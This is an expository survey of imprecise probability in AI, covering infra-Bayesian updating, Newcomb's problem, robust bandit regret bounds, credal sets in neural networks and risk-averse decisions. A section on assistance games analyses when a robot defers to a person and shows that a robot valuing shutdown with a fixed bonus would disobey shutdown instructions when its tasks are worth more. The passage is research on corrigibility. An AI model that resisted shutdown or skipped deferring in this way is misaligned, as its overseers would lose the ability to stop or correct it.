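Before the toss, the agent prefers planning to say "tails". If the coin lands heads and the agent conditions in the ordinary way, the two answers look equally good. The infra-Bayesian update keeps an offset of 0.5 for COPY and 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS, which is what the agent would have earned in each if the coin had landed tails. Adding these offsets to the 0.5 or 0 that each answer contributes after heads reproduces the first two rows. Rescaling turns the lowest values into 0 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", so the agent keeps to its plan.

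The method works in general because each a-measure still gives every continuation the value that the whole plan had before the observation, and rescaling doesn't change the order of these values. For a single distribution, the offset is the same whatever the agent does next, so it cancels out and the update reduces to Bayes' rule.

The same calculation solves the status-light problem, in which a patch works with probability 2/3 and the light's connection to the patch is unknown. Suppose the agent earns 1 for a correct prediction and has planned to say "works" whatever the light shows. After a red light, it also counts what it would have earned after a green one. Saying "works" is then worth 2/3 under every distribution in the set, while tossing a coin could be worth as little as 1/3, so the agent no longer switches to the coin.

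Gilboa and Schmeidler had described an equivalent rule in 1993 for updating preferences between acts. Their rule fixes an act h for the cases the evidence rules out. After learning A, the agent prefers f to g if it previously preferred "f if A, otherwise h" to "g if A, otherwise h". The new formulation states the rule in terms of measures and connects it to reinforcement learning.

To keep the agent consistent, the update rule makes its new belief depend on its plan and utilities as well as on the evidence, so two systems with the same data but different goals will end up with different infradistributions. A doctor who only wants to know how likely the patch is to work after a red light can't get that probability from either one. The rule also protects only against dangers that the agent included from the start. If the original set of environments leaves out an attacker who acts after seeing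 the light, the agent will keep to a plan that the attacker can exploit.

### Predictors and Newcomb's problem

Some environments, such as the standard example of Newcomb's problem, respond to what an agent is disposed to do as well as what it does. In the version that Aryal and colleagues use, the agent may take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent box that holds $1. The opaque box holds $10 if a predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise.

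Diffractor and Vanessa represent such problems as sets of ordinary environments using what they call the "Nirvana trick". Each environment has a fixed prediction, and an agent that acts against it receives an enormous reward. If the prediction is correct, taking one box earns $10 and taking both earns $1. The worst case for either choice is a correct prediction, because a wrong one earns the enormous reward. A maximin agent therefore compares $10 with $1 and takes one box.

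The trick can fail if a wrong prediction stops the agent from ever proving it wrong. Suppose a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if the driver predicts that the traveller will pay afterwards. If the driver wrongly predicts that the traveller won't pay, the traveller dies in the desert without a chance to prove otherwise. Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* describes a theorem that links good performance in the translated problem to good performance in the original. The theorem holds under a condition called pseudocausality, which roughly excludes such cases.

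Aryal and colleagues tested Newcomb's problem with predictors of different accuracy. If α is the chance of a correct prediction, taking one box is worth 10α on average and taking both is worth 11 − 10α, so one box is better when α is above 0.55. Their agent chose correctly on both sides of this threshold. But they had given it the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the way the prediction depended on its policy, so each policy had a single expected value, and the agent had nothing to learn and no worst case to guard against. The result shows the benefit of evaluating whole policies, which an agent with exact probabilities could also do.

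### Robust bandits

An agent with partial hypotheses still has to find out which of them are true. Researchers study this first in bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses an action, called an arm after the levers of slot machines, and sees only the result of that choice. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, introduced a version with credal sets, which later papers call robust bandits. A hypothesis h assigns a credal set h(x) to each arm x. One hypothesis, h\*, is true, and the learner doesn't know which. In each round:

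1. The learner picks an arm x.
2. An adversary picks any distribution in h\*(x), and may use everything that has happened so far.
3. The learner sees an outcome drawn from that distribution and receives a reward that depends on the arm and the outcome.

Under the true hypothesis, the guaranteed value of an arm is its lowest expected reward over the credal set. Let V\* be the highest guaranteed value of any arm. The learner's regret after T rounds is

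R_T = T × V\* − (expected total reward).

If regret grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per round shrinks to zero. In the long run, the learner then does at least as well as a maximin agent that knew h\* from the start.

Suppose a new patch arrives at the hospital each day, and the true hypothesis is the credal set from the patch example. Testing has the highest guaranteed value, 3.1, so the benchmark over 1,000 patches is 3,100. With only three actions, the system needs no new theory to reach it. Kosoy and Pathak point out that robust bandits with finitely many arms reduce to adversarial bandits, for which an older algorithm, Exp3, already keeps regret to the order of √T without using the hypotheses.

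The new theory is for problems with a very large or infinite number of arms. Kosoy's example is a city that sets the timing of its traffic lights each day. Two roads lead from a residential area, one to the beach and one to the cinema, and a third road crosses both. The expected traffic on the third road and the expected total from the residential area are constant but unknown. The split between beach and cinema can change from day to day with the weather, the films or the lights themselves.

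A standard stochastic bandit assumes that each arm has a fixed reward distribution, which the residents' choices rule out. Algorithms for adversarial bandits with infinitely many arms need the reward to vary smoothly with the timing, but drivers may suddenly change their route when a red light exceeds some length. A credal set can specify the two constants and leave the division open. The timing with the best worst-case guarantee then gives residents the same average wait at both junctions. If one wait were shorter, the city could lengthen it to match the other, which would help the crossing traffic without making the worst case worse for residents. The learner still has to discover the two constants to know how long that wait should be.

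### How fast an agent can learn

Kosoy's algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the data and picks the one with the highest guaranteed value. It plays that hypothesis's best arm until the average outcome narrows the set substantially, then picks again. If the chosen hypothesis is right, the learner gets the reward that hypothesis guarantees. If it is wrong, the results soon help to exclude it. The table shows how the main bounds grow, omitting logarithmic factors and some constants. Z is the number of dimensions needed to describe the hypotheses.

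| Source | Problem | Bound on regret | Shown to run in polynomial time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Linear robust bandits | Z²√T | No |
| Appel and Kosoy | Linear robust bandits | Z√T | No |
| Appel and Kosoy | Robust reinforcement learning | H√(S³AT) | No |
| Kosoy and Pathak | A special case of linear robust bandits | √T, times a polynomial in the dimensions | Yes |

In the third row, S is the number of possible states, A is the number of possible actions, H is the number of steps in each episode, and T is the number of episodes. The best earlier bound for such problems grew as T^(2/3). For a million episodes, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000, though the constants also matter.

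Appel and Kosoy's method has a component that works like a prediction market, an idea they trace partly to logical induction. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who reliably gains wealth if the hypothesis is true and the market's forecasts differ from it. A pessimistic bettor gains wealth if the forecasts predict more reward than the agent receives. The market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. No bettor can keep gaining forever, because its wealth would eventually exceed that total, so the forecasts can't stay wrong or too optimistic for long. With 1,000 hypotheses, the total error, measured by a squared distance between distributions, stays below about 12 with 99 percent probability, however many rounds the agent plays.

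The linear theory covers only hypotheses that state equations, such as "the expected traffic is exactly θ, for some unknown θ". It doesn't cover inequalities, such as "the patch works with probability at least 0.7". The restriction is awkward because engineers' knowledge often takes the form of inequalities. Kosoy found that simple examples with inequalities often have poor regret bounds. The restriction doesn't affect the hospital as long as the hospital has only three actions.

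### Which problems a computer can handle

Kosoy and Pathak ask when a learner can also make its choices in reasonable computing time. In their setting, the arms are points in one ball and the outcomes are points in another, each of any dimension, and the reward is a linear function of both. A hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the arm to the expected outcome. They also require the solutions of these equations to cut through the ball of outcomes at an angle rather than graze its surface.

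Their algorithm plays in blocks. It stores what it has learned about the equations as an ellipsoid, which starts small and grows to include the average outcomes it observes. For each arm, it calculates the lowest reward over all outcomes, after adding a penalty to outcomes far outside the ellipsoid. It plays the arm for which this value is highest until the block's average outcome is too far outside the ellipsoid to be explained by noise, then enlarges the ellipsoid and starts a new block. Each completed block at least doubles a measure of the ellipsoid's size, so the number of blocks grows only with the logarithm of T.

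If λ is the weight on the penalty, each block adds about λ to the regret and each round adds about 1/λ. The total is roughly λ log T + T/λ. Setting λ to √T balances the two terms and gives the √T bound. No learner can improve on this growth rate, because the problem includes ordinary linear bandits, for which earlier researchers had proved a √T lower bound. Kosoy and Pathak's first method, with blocks of fixed length, reached only T^(2/3), and the AI model GPT-6 Astra found the improvement to √T.

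Small changes make the problem NP-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. One is to replace the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the set of all distributions over a finite list of outcomes. A hospital would have outcomes of this kind if it chose among infinitely many combinations of settings and recorded only "works", "no effect" or "harm". Another change is to replace the ball of arms with a general polytope, a shape with flat faces. A third is to let the equations depend on the hypothesis in a more complicated way.

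In these cases, even an agent that knows the true hypothesis can't efficiently find the best arm. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which finding the best arm is easy but learning the hypothesis is hard. Partial hypotheses were meant to help agents that lack the resources to use a full model, but these results show that a partial model can also require too many resources.

### The first working agent

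Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first proof of concept of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. It stores an infradistribution as a finite list of the a-measures at the corners of the set, and updates each of them. Given a single a-measure on ordinary two-armed bandits, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent, as expected from the theory.

Aryal and colleagues next gave the agent two arms that each give a reward of 1 with an unknown probability, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The probabilities could change in every round. The agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. At worst, the first arm's probability is 0.7 and the second's is 0.4, so the agent misses an average of 0.3 per round. An agent that always chose the first arm could miss 0.5. The Bayesian agents in the comparison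 were certain that the two probabilities were at particular ends of their ranges, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm. The experiment shows that a bad prior can reduce an agent's reward, but not that a sensible Bayesian would do worse.

In their last experiment, the agent has to learn which of two arms is more likely to give a reward of 1. The probability is 0.7 for one arm and 0.3 for the other. In a "risky" world, the 0.7 arm is also a trap that sometimes causes a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has ordinary probabilities for which arm is which, but none for whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents have a prior for both. The table shows results for agents that always take the action with the highest value, with regret measured against an agent that knows the true world.

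| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

Bayesian agents that used Thompson sampling, which picks actions at random according to how likely each is to be best, did about as badly with the wrong prior. Their catastrophe rate was 64.5 percent.

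These figures are consistent with runs of 100 rounds and a trap that springs 1 percent of the time. Each pull of the trapped arm then lowers expected reward by 9.6, so the infra-Bayesian agent typically pulled it once in a risky world. In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm lowers expected reward by 0.4, so a regret of 39.6 means the agent chose that arm in 99 of 100 rounds.

The Bayesian agent's failure required a very bad prior. If q is its current probability that the world is risky, the better-paying arm is worth 0.7 − 10q and the other is worth 0.3. Once the agent knows which arm is which, it avoids the trap whenever q is above 0.04. An engineer who had no idea whether the world was risky could have prevented most of the damage by choosing a prior of one half.

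When risky worlds are rare, caution also adds more regret than it prevents. Even if the Bayesian agent had pulled the trapped arm in every round of every risky run, its average regret would have risen by only about 9.6, far less than the infra-Bayesian agent lost in a typical safe run. The case for the infra-Bayesian agent is stronger if nobody knows whether the share of risky worlds is nearer to 1 percent or 99 percent, or if a catastrophe is much worse than the 1,000 in the payoff table.

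The implementation handles only problems with finitely many outcomes and a small number of hypotheses. The problems are also stateless, so the agent's actions don't change the situation it faces next. Aryal and colleagues report that the agent's regret, by their measure, still grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

### What the guarantee is worth

Supporters say infra-Bayesianism could lead to safer AI because it offers guarantees without a full model of the world. Kosoy herself calls the regret in these guarantees a "weaker notion" than the usual one, because it measures the learner against the worst case that the true hypothesis allows. Suppose the hospital's patches really have probabilities of 0.86, 0.08 and 0.06, but the system's only true hypothesis is the credal set from the patch example. A learner that averaged 3.1 per patch would have no regret, although applying every patch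 would have averaged 5.6.

A more informative hypothesis improves the guarantee. Several partial hypotheses can be true at once, and Appel and Kosoy note that a learner with low regret on all of them will do about as well as the most favourable one guarantees. If the system also considered the hypothesis "works with probability at least 0.86 and harm at most 0.06", its guarantee would rise to 5.6. The vacuous hypothesis is always true but guarantees only 0, the value of waiting. If all the system's hypotheses are false, the theorems give no guarantee. Partial hypotheses make realizability much easier to satisfy, but someone still has to supply hypotheses that are both true and useful.

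Researchers accept the weaker benchmark because stronger ones can be too hard to meet. Appel and Kosoy cite a proof that, for some robust reinforcement learning problems, regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with episode length.

The bandit algorithms are also less cautious than one might expect from the word "maximin". They assume the worst case within each hypothesis, but act on whichever hypothesis consistent with the data has the best worst case. Suppose the hospital's system knows that patches work with probability at least 0.7, and has two hypotheses, that the risk of harm is at most 2 percent and that it is at most 20 percent. If the limit is 2 percent, applying a patch is worth at least 6. If it is 20 percent, the best guarantee is 3.1, from testing. An optimistic learner would begin by applying patches untested, and would stop only after enough of them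 had done harm.

This way of learning is sound if the hospital can recover from each mistake. The bandit theorems assume that it can, because the same guaranteed value is available in every round, whatever happened before. They do not cover actions that would close the hospital permanently, so an operator would have to rule those out before letting the system learn.

### AIXI's missing probability

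Imprecise probability also appears in the theory of AIXI, an idealised and much more powerful agent. AIXI maximises its expected reward under a mixture of all the hypotheses in a very large class. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) defines this class as the "lower-semicomputable semimeasures", which a computer can approximate from below. Each hypothesis ν has weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that describes ν. AIXI isn't computable, so no bounded agent could run it.

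The probabilities in a semimeasure may add up to less than 1. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that this happens because the interaction between agent and environment may end at a finite time. For example, a hypothesis might give probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 to the two possible next observations and leave 0.2 unassigned. Researchers have sometimes interpreted the missing 0.2 as the agent's chance of dying.

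When an agent's probabilities for the next observation sum to less than 1, the missing probability can be read as the chance that the agent dies. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) argue that reading it as total ignorance about what comes next is just as natural. They calculate expected utilities with the Choquet integral, which here gives the lowest expectation over all the ways to share out the missing probability. Suppose the agent gives probability 0.5 to an observation worth 4 and 0.3 to one worth 2, leaving 0.2 missing. If the agent treats the 0.2 as death, with a value of 0, its expectation is 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 = 2.6. If it treats the 0.2 as ignorance, the worst case adds the 0.2 to the second observation, and the expectation is 3.0.

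The two readings agree if the worst possible future is also worth 0, and Wyeth and Hutter recover AIXI's standard value function as a special case of their own value function. The readings differ in general because the death reading allows death to have any value, including one higher than that of every possible future. Wyeth and Hutter show that the Choquet integral can't reproduce every expected utility that the death reading allows.

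An AIXI agent that treats the gap as ignorance assumes the worst about whatever its hypotheses leave open, as an infra-Bayesian agent does. But its gaps appear where a hypothesis stops making predictions, whereas an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can predict the odd bits of a sequence while leaving the even bits open.

The interpretation of the gap can change what the agent does. Suppose the two observations are worth −1 and −3, and the agent can either gamble on them or take a certain loss of 1.5. If the gap means death, with a value of 0, the gamble is worth −1.4 and the agent takes it, because death is worth more than either observation. If the gap means ignorance, the gamble is worth −2.0 and the agent takes the certain loss.

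## Imprecise probability in machine learning and AI risk assessment, to 2026

In 1996 Walley compared four measures of uncertainty proposed for expert systems, which are programs that reason from rules and facts supplied by specialists. The measures were ordinary probabilities, lower and upper previsions, belief functions and possibility measures. He treated all four as types of lower or upper prevision and concluded that each suits some problems, but only lower and upper previsions are general enough for the most common kinds of uncertainty. Most AI systems now learn from data instead of relying on hand-written rules, and researchers have adapted credal sets and belief functions for these systems.

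### From a neural network to a credal set

A neural network classifier usually gives each class a single probability. A probability of 0.5 for "harm" could reflect randomness, as with a coin toss, or ignorance, if the network was trained on too few similar examples. Machine-learning researchers call randomness aleatoric uncertainty and ignorance epistemic uncertainty. More data can reduce ignorance but not randomness.

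Engineers can separate the two by getting several distributions for the same input. One way is to train an ensemble, a group of networks that start from different random settings. Another is to train a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its settings, and predict with several settings drawn from that distribution. *probly* (2026), a paper about software for such methods, describes a simple way to get a credal set from an ensemble of ten networks. For each class, the software finds the lowest and highest probability that any network gives, then keeps every distribution within those limits.

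Suppose three networks assess the hospital's patch. The last two columns show what applying and testing are worth under each prediction.

| | Works | No effect | Harm | Apply now | Test on a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 9.1 | 5.68 |
| Network B | 0.84 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 1.4 | 4.32 |
| Network C | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 6.3 | 4.34 |
| Average | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 5.6 | 4.78 |

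A system that averages the predictions will apply the patch. In the credal set, "works" has a probability of 0.78 to 0.96, "no effect" 0.02 to 0.19 and "harm" 0.01 to 0.14. The lowest expected value is 0.8 for applying and 3.90 for testing, so a maximin system will test. Both minimums occur at (0.78, 0.08, 0.14), a distribution that no weighted average of the three networks' predictions can produce. If the system kept only those weighted averages, the minimums would be 1.4 and 4.32. Storing a range for each class loses information, as did converting the engineers' comparative judgements into bounds on events.

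Researchers often measure randomness by entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which is 0 bits for a certain outcome and 1 bit for a fair coin. The average prediction has an entropy of 0.72 bits, while the three networks' own entropies average 0.63. Bayesians usually attribute the 0.63 bits to randomness and the other 0.09 to ignorance, which shows up as disagreement between the networks. If all three networks had predicted (0.86, 0.08, 0.06), the average would be the same but the measured ignorance would be zero. For a credal set, a common measure of ignorance is the highest entropy in the set minus the lowest, here 0.98 − 0.27 = 0.71 bits. The two measures of ignorance are on different scales, so each is useful only for comparing one input with another.

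*Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches fairly by building both from the same networks' predictions. Across 14 benchmarks and six kinds of underlying model, neither was consistently better, and the results depended heavily on the measure of uncertainty. This is unsurprising, because a credal set made from a list of predictions contains no information beyond the list. The set can still change what an agent does, but only if the agent acts on the set itself rather than on one distribution picked from it. When a single distribution is required, the *probly* software picks a point between the bounds by the same rule as the earlier work on conformal credal sets. For the patch, this gives about (0.851, 0.087, 0.061). Under that distribution, applying the patch has an expected value of 5.44 and testing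 has 4.71, so the agent would no longer act cautiously.

### Networks with set-valued outputs

Engineers can also train networks to produce imprecise outputs directly. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) reviews "credal deep ensembles", whose networks output a range of probabilities for each class. These ensembles were better than ordinary ones at detecting unfamiliar inputs and performed about as well on familiar inputs.

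Manchingal (2025), in *Epistemic Deep Learning*, uses belief functions instead. A belief function spreads a total weight of 1 over sets of outcomes. The belief in an event is the weight on sets that lie entirely inside it, and its plausibility is the weight on sets that overlap it. Suppose a network puts 0.78 on "works", 0.12 on the pair "no effect or harm", and 0.10 on all three outcomes. The belief in harm is 0 and its plausibility is 0.22. To get a single distribution, the system divides each set's weight equally among its members, which gives harm a probability of about 0.093.

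Ten classes form 1,013 sets of two or more, so Manchingal's network uses only 20 of them, chosen by how much the classes overlap. In training, the target is 1 for every set that contains the correct class and 0 for every other set. The table gives results for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The detection score is the chance that the network assigns a higher uncertainty to a photograph of a house number, which it was never trained on, than to one of an animal or vehicle.

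| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Detection score | Training time | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-function network | 93.5% | 0.048 | 0.949 | 113 min | 1.9 ms |
| Standard network | 92.1% | 0.067 | 0.931 | 85 min | 1.9 ms |
| Ensemble of five | 92.7% | 0.048 | 0.938 | 427 min | 13,164 ms |
| Bayesian network | 90.0% | 0.059 | 0.881 | 108 min | 7.1 ms |

The belief-function network did slightly better than the standard one but took a third longer to train. It matched the ensemble's calibration with about a quarter of the training time. The ensemble's 13 seconds per image is hard to explain, since five networks that take 1.9 milliseconds each should need about 10 milliseconds. Manchingal trained all the methods under largely the same conditions instead of tuning each one, so some baselines could probably do better. On a much harder set of unfamiliar images, the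 detection score was 0.60 for the belief-function network, 0.55 for the ensemble and 0.54 for the standard network. Guessing would score 0.50.

The network's outputs can also be slightly incoherent. For one photograph of a horse, Manchingal reports a belief of 0.99992 in "horse" but 0.99987 in "horse or deer", although the second event happens whenever the first does. A system that used such numbers as betting prices would need to correct them first.

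### Credal sets for costly mistakes

A system that recognises unfamiliar photographs can still make poor decisions. In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) tested decisions in which rare mistakes cause very large losses. They judge a system by its conditional value-at-risk, the average loss in the worst share τ of cases (the worst tenth when τ = 0.1).

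Their method, CreWare, needs only one trained network:

1. Compare the new input with the training examples, using the network's internal representation of each, and give more weight to the closer examples.
2. Add up the weights for each class. The totals act as counts of similar past cases, and their shares give a best estimate.
3. Keep every distribution that makes those counts at least α times as likely as the best estimate does.

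The fewer similar cases there are, the more distributions remain. Suppose the hospital has applied k similar patches and none did harm. If the chance of harm is h, that record has probability (1 − h)ᵏ, so the upper limit on h is 1 − α^(1/k). The best estimate of h is zero for any k, but with α = 0.15 the upper limit is 0.85 after one patch, 0.21 after eight and 0.09 after twenty.

To choose an action, the system counts only the part of each loss above a threshold, which it sets using held-out data. It then takes the action with the smallest worst-case expected excess loss over the credal set. With τ = 1, this rule is ordinary maximin. Smaller values of τ make the system cautious about bad outcomes as well as uncertain probabilities.

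In a simulated emergency department, the system had to choose what to do with each patient. The table gives the costs.

| True condition | Send home | Treat for flu | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Flu | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Sepsis | 20 | 14 | 2 |

Some patients with sepsis had unusual symptoms, and the training data included only about 6 of 120 such cases. A standard network that minimised expected cost had an average cost of 1.63 overall and 10.2 in the worst tenth of cases. CreWare cut the worst-tenth average to 6.7 but raised the overall average to 1.97. Applying the same decision rule to the standard network's single distribution, or to a credal set from ten networks, also reduced the worst costs but roughly tripled the overall average, because those systems sent nearly everyone to intensive care.

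The advantage depended on having little data. With 30 of the unusual cases in training, the standard network's worst-tenth cost fell to 7.4, and the ensemble's credal set scored 6.36, slightly better than CreWare's 6.49. A precise method that trains a network on its largest losses failed to avoid the catastrophic decisions only when the data included no unusual cases. The simulation also suits CreWare because its sets widen far from most of the training data, where the unusual patients lie. If those patients had looked exactly like healthy ones, comparing symptoms would have given no warning.

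Löhr and colleagues also simulated a car that can take a short road through three hazards, each with a 10 percent chance of a crash, or a long detour. The short road has a crash rate of about 27 percent but a higher average reward, 20.4 against 14. A risk-averse agent that used best estimates took the short road until its data included a crash. The credal agent never crashed, but its safety depended on having enough data about the detour. It had 1,000 safe observations of each ordinary square, which still left a worst-case crash probability of 4.6 percent for the whole detour. With 100 observations of each square, it would have been about 38 percent.

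The credal agent kept taking the detour even when it had enough data to know the hazards well, so part of its caution came from the risk measure rather than ignorance. The patch example shows the same effect. With the credal set from the three networks and τ = 0.1, the system would wait, because the worst tenth of test results could all be harmful and waiting never loses anything. It would test only if τ were above 0.35. But the patch payoffs are utilities, which already reflect how bad each result is, so applying this measure to them counts the hospital's caution twice. The measure makes more sense for costs in money or other raw units.

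### Whether the sets contain the truth

Maximin's guarantee can fail if the credal set leaves out the true probabilities, which can easily happen with ensembles. Suppose the true probability of a class behaves like one more prediction from the same source as the ensemble's. With M networks, it is equally likely to take any of M + 1 places in the ranking, so it falls between the lowest and highest predictions with probability (M − 1) / (M + 1). That is 50 percent for three networks and 82 percent for ten. These figures are optimistic because networks trained on the same data tend to share mistakes. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* describes a finding by Kirsch that the members of a large ensemble can behave like far fewer models.

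The likelihood method has a similar weakness. For a single probability and plenty of data, Wilks' theorem links α to how often the range contains the truth. The value of 0.15 in the driving task corresponds to about 95 percent. Löhr and colleagues set α to 0.95 for the emergency department and the detection of unfamiliar images, which corresponds to only about 25 percent. The theorem applies only roughly to their weighted counts, but readers shouldn't assume that such narrow ranges contain the truth 95 percent of the time.

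CreWare's coverage was competitive with that of other methods on photographs that many people had labelled, with the shares of labels treated as the true probabilities. The paper leaves open whether CreWare can have a formal guarantee like that of conformal methods. Its sets responded better to unfamiliar data than the ten-network credal set did. When networks trained on blood cells were given breast scans, CreWare had a detection score of 0.983 and the ten-network set scored 0.025, meaning that the ten-network set was almost always wider, as measured by entropy, for the familiar images.

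### An assistant that defers to people

An AI system may also be unsure what the people it serves want. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study this with an "assistance game", in which a robot's only goal is to maximise a person's utility. Their version runs as follows:

1. Chance settles the person's utility function and her tendency to make mistakes.
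2. She sends the robot a list of her preferences between pairs of acts.
3. The robot uses Bayes' rule to estimate her utilities and picks an act that may improve on the status quo.
4. The robot carries out the act, does nothing, or defers. If it defers, she either allows the act or switches the robot off.

Suppose the robot thinks that applying a patch is worth 6 to an engineer with probability 0.6 and −4 with probability 0.4, while doing nothing is worth 0. Acting at once has an expected value of 2. If the engineer always chooses what is best for her, deferring to her has an expected value of 0.6 × 6 = 3.6. The average of the larger of two values is at least the larger of their averages, so a robot loses no expected value by deferring to a perfectly rational person, as long as asking does not itself reduce the value of the outcome.

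If the engineer makes the wrong choice in a fraction e of cases, deferring is worth 3.6 − 5.2e, so the robot should defer only if e is below about 31 percent. A robot that is certain the patch is worth 6 gets 6 by acting and 6(1 − e) by deferring, so it will never defer to someone who makes mistakes. Uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient for deference to a fallible person. In 1,000 simulations, a robot that kept only its best estimate of the person's utilities never deferred.

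The second argument is about people who can't compare all their options. An engineer may care about patient safety and staff time but have no fixed exchange rate between them. If she must choose between an act that is better for safety and one that saves more staff time, her answers may vary. The robot will mistake this variation for error, which makes deferring to her less attractive. Benavoli and colleagues would let her say that she can't compare the two acts. The robot then learns a separate utility function for each value and compares acts by maximality or E-admissibility, using utility functions in place of probability distributions.

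Benavoli and colleagues state that deferring to a rational person is then "never dominated", meaning that no other action is better on every value. But this result depends on what the person does when she can't compare the options, and in their model she keeps the status quo. Suppose that applying the patch is equally likely to gain 10 on safety and lose 1 on staff time, or to lose 1 on safety and gain 10 on staff time. In both cases she can't compare the patch with the status quo, so she refuses it and deferring gains nothing, while acting at once gains an average of 4.5 on each value. A robot that compares averages should then act without asking. The example shows how much their results depend on a restriction they state, that one action is strictly better than the other.

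Their last argument is about shutdown. If obeying a shutdown instruction is worth a fixed bonus, a robot will disobey whenever the tasks it could finish are worth more than that bonus. They propose a lexicographic utility, which compares acts first by whether they obey the instruction and considers the tasks only to break ties. This works in their model, where each act either obeys or disobeys. But if acts only change the probability that shutdown succeeds, the robot should give up any amount of useful work to raise that probability by one in a billion. They recognise this problem for a rule such as "do not kill", which might stop a robot from driving at all, but consider shutdown instructions clearer.

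All these results assume that the robot's goal is the person's utility, and Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees weaken if the robot and the person hold different beliefs about the world. The robot's beliefs are also precise. Benavoli and colleagues answer critics who think AI systems should learn with sets of probabilities by arguing that a precise Bayesian learner can still learn a person's imprecise attitudes. Their paper gives reasons for AI systems to be uncertain and to allow for incomplete human preferences, but no reason to represent the systems' beliefs as credal sets.

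### Beliefs as scores of inconsistency

In July 2026 Dalrymple, who proposed the bet on a coin or a die, described a belief more generally as a function B that scores every probability distribution p by how inconsistent p is with what the agent thinks. B must be lower semicontinuous, meaning that if a sequence of distributions approaches p, the score of p can't be higher than the limit of their scores.

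A credal set is the special case in which B is 0 for every distribution in the set and infinite for every other. An ordinary Bayesian with distribution π uses the relative entropy,

B(p) = Σ p(ω) log[p(ω) / π(ω)],

which is 0 only when p equals π. The belief that two patches are independent gives 0 to every distribution under which they are independent. No credal set can express exactly that belief, because averaging two such distributions can destroy the independence. Infra-Bayesian beliefs are another special case.

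An agent combines beliefs by adding their scores. Adding the scores for "works with probability at least 0.7" and "harm between 0.02 and 0.20" gives the credal set for the patch, since a distribution's total score is 0 only if it satisfies both. The agent also learns from evidence by adding scores. If it starts with π = (0.86, 0.08, 0.06) and adds an infinite score for any distribution that gives "no effect" positive probability, the lowest total is −log 0.92, or about 0.083, at the usual Bayesian answer of (0.935, 0, 0.065). Standard updating discards this score, but Dalrymple keeps it as a measure of how poorly the evidence fitted the agent's model.

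Oliver Richardson, who developed probabilistic dependency graphs with Joseph Halpern, questioned whether such general functions are practical. In these graphs, arrows between variables carry conditional probabilities and levels of confidence, and the arrows may contradict one another. Each graph gives every distribution an inconsistency score, so it is also a belief in Dalrymple's sense. Richardson argued that choosing a score for every possible distribution is far harder than choosing one distribution, whereas a graph requires a few local judgements. He challenged Dalrymple to find a realistic belief that the graphs could not express. One of Dalrymple's answers was a random process that varies continuously in space and time. Such a process needs infinitely many variables, and a graph has finitely many.

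Another participant replied that the general theory can't be more of a burden, since anyone who likes graphs can still use them to specify the function. Richardson answered that more freedom can mean more work, as with low-level programming languages. He also pointed out that different graphs can produce the same function. An agent might have judged the probability of X and then of Y given X, or the probability of Y and then of X given Y. If it later finds that one of its judgements was faulty, it needs to know which judgements it made, and the function doesn't record this. The other participant found this point compelling.

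Dalrymple largely agreed about the division of labour. He called Richardson's graphs the best published language for writing beliefs down, and meant his functions to describe the beliefs written in such a language. This division seems right, because engineers can state beliefs in graphs, credal sets or ordinary distributions and then compare them. The functions don't choose an action, so for that Dalrymple favours a rule by Halpern and Samantha Leung that minimises the largest regret after giving less weight to less plausible distributions. One reader asked for simple applications that the theory handles well. These would test its value better than its generality does.

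### Belief and plausibility of an AI catastrophe

Experts disagree widely about the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. In a study that *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites, a group of concerned experts put it at 0.25 and a group of sceptics at 0.001. The brief, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, recommends asking about more than a single probability.

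Lohn imagines someone who has seen only three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Between one and four of the six faces must have a star, so the belief in rolling a star is 1/6 and its plausibility is 4/6. Someone who assumes the hidden faces resemble the visible ones would put the probability at 1/3. In Walley's terms, someone who assumes nothing about the hidden faces would pay up to 1/6 for a ticket that pays 1 if a star is rolled, and would sell one for 4/6 or more.

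Policymakers would continue to ask for a probability, but would add two questions:

1. How strong is the evidence that this will happen?
2. How strong is the evidence that it will not happen?

The first answer, C, is the belief in a catastrophe. If the second answer is N, the plausibility of a catastrophe is 1 − N. The remainder, I = 1 − C − N, is ignorance. For the die, C, N and I are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6.

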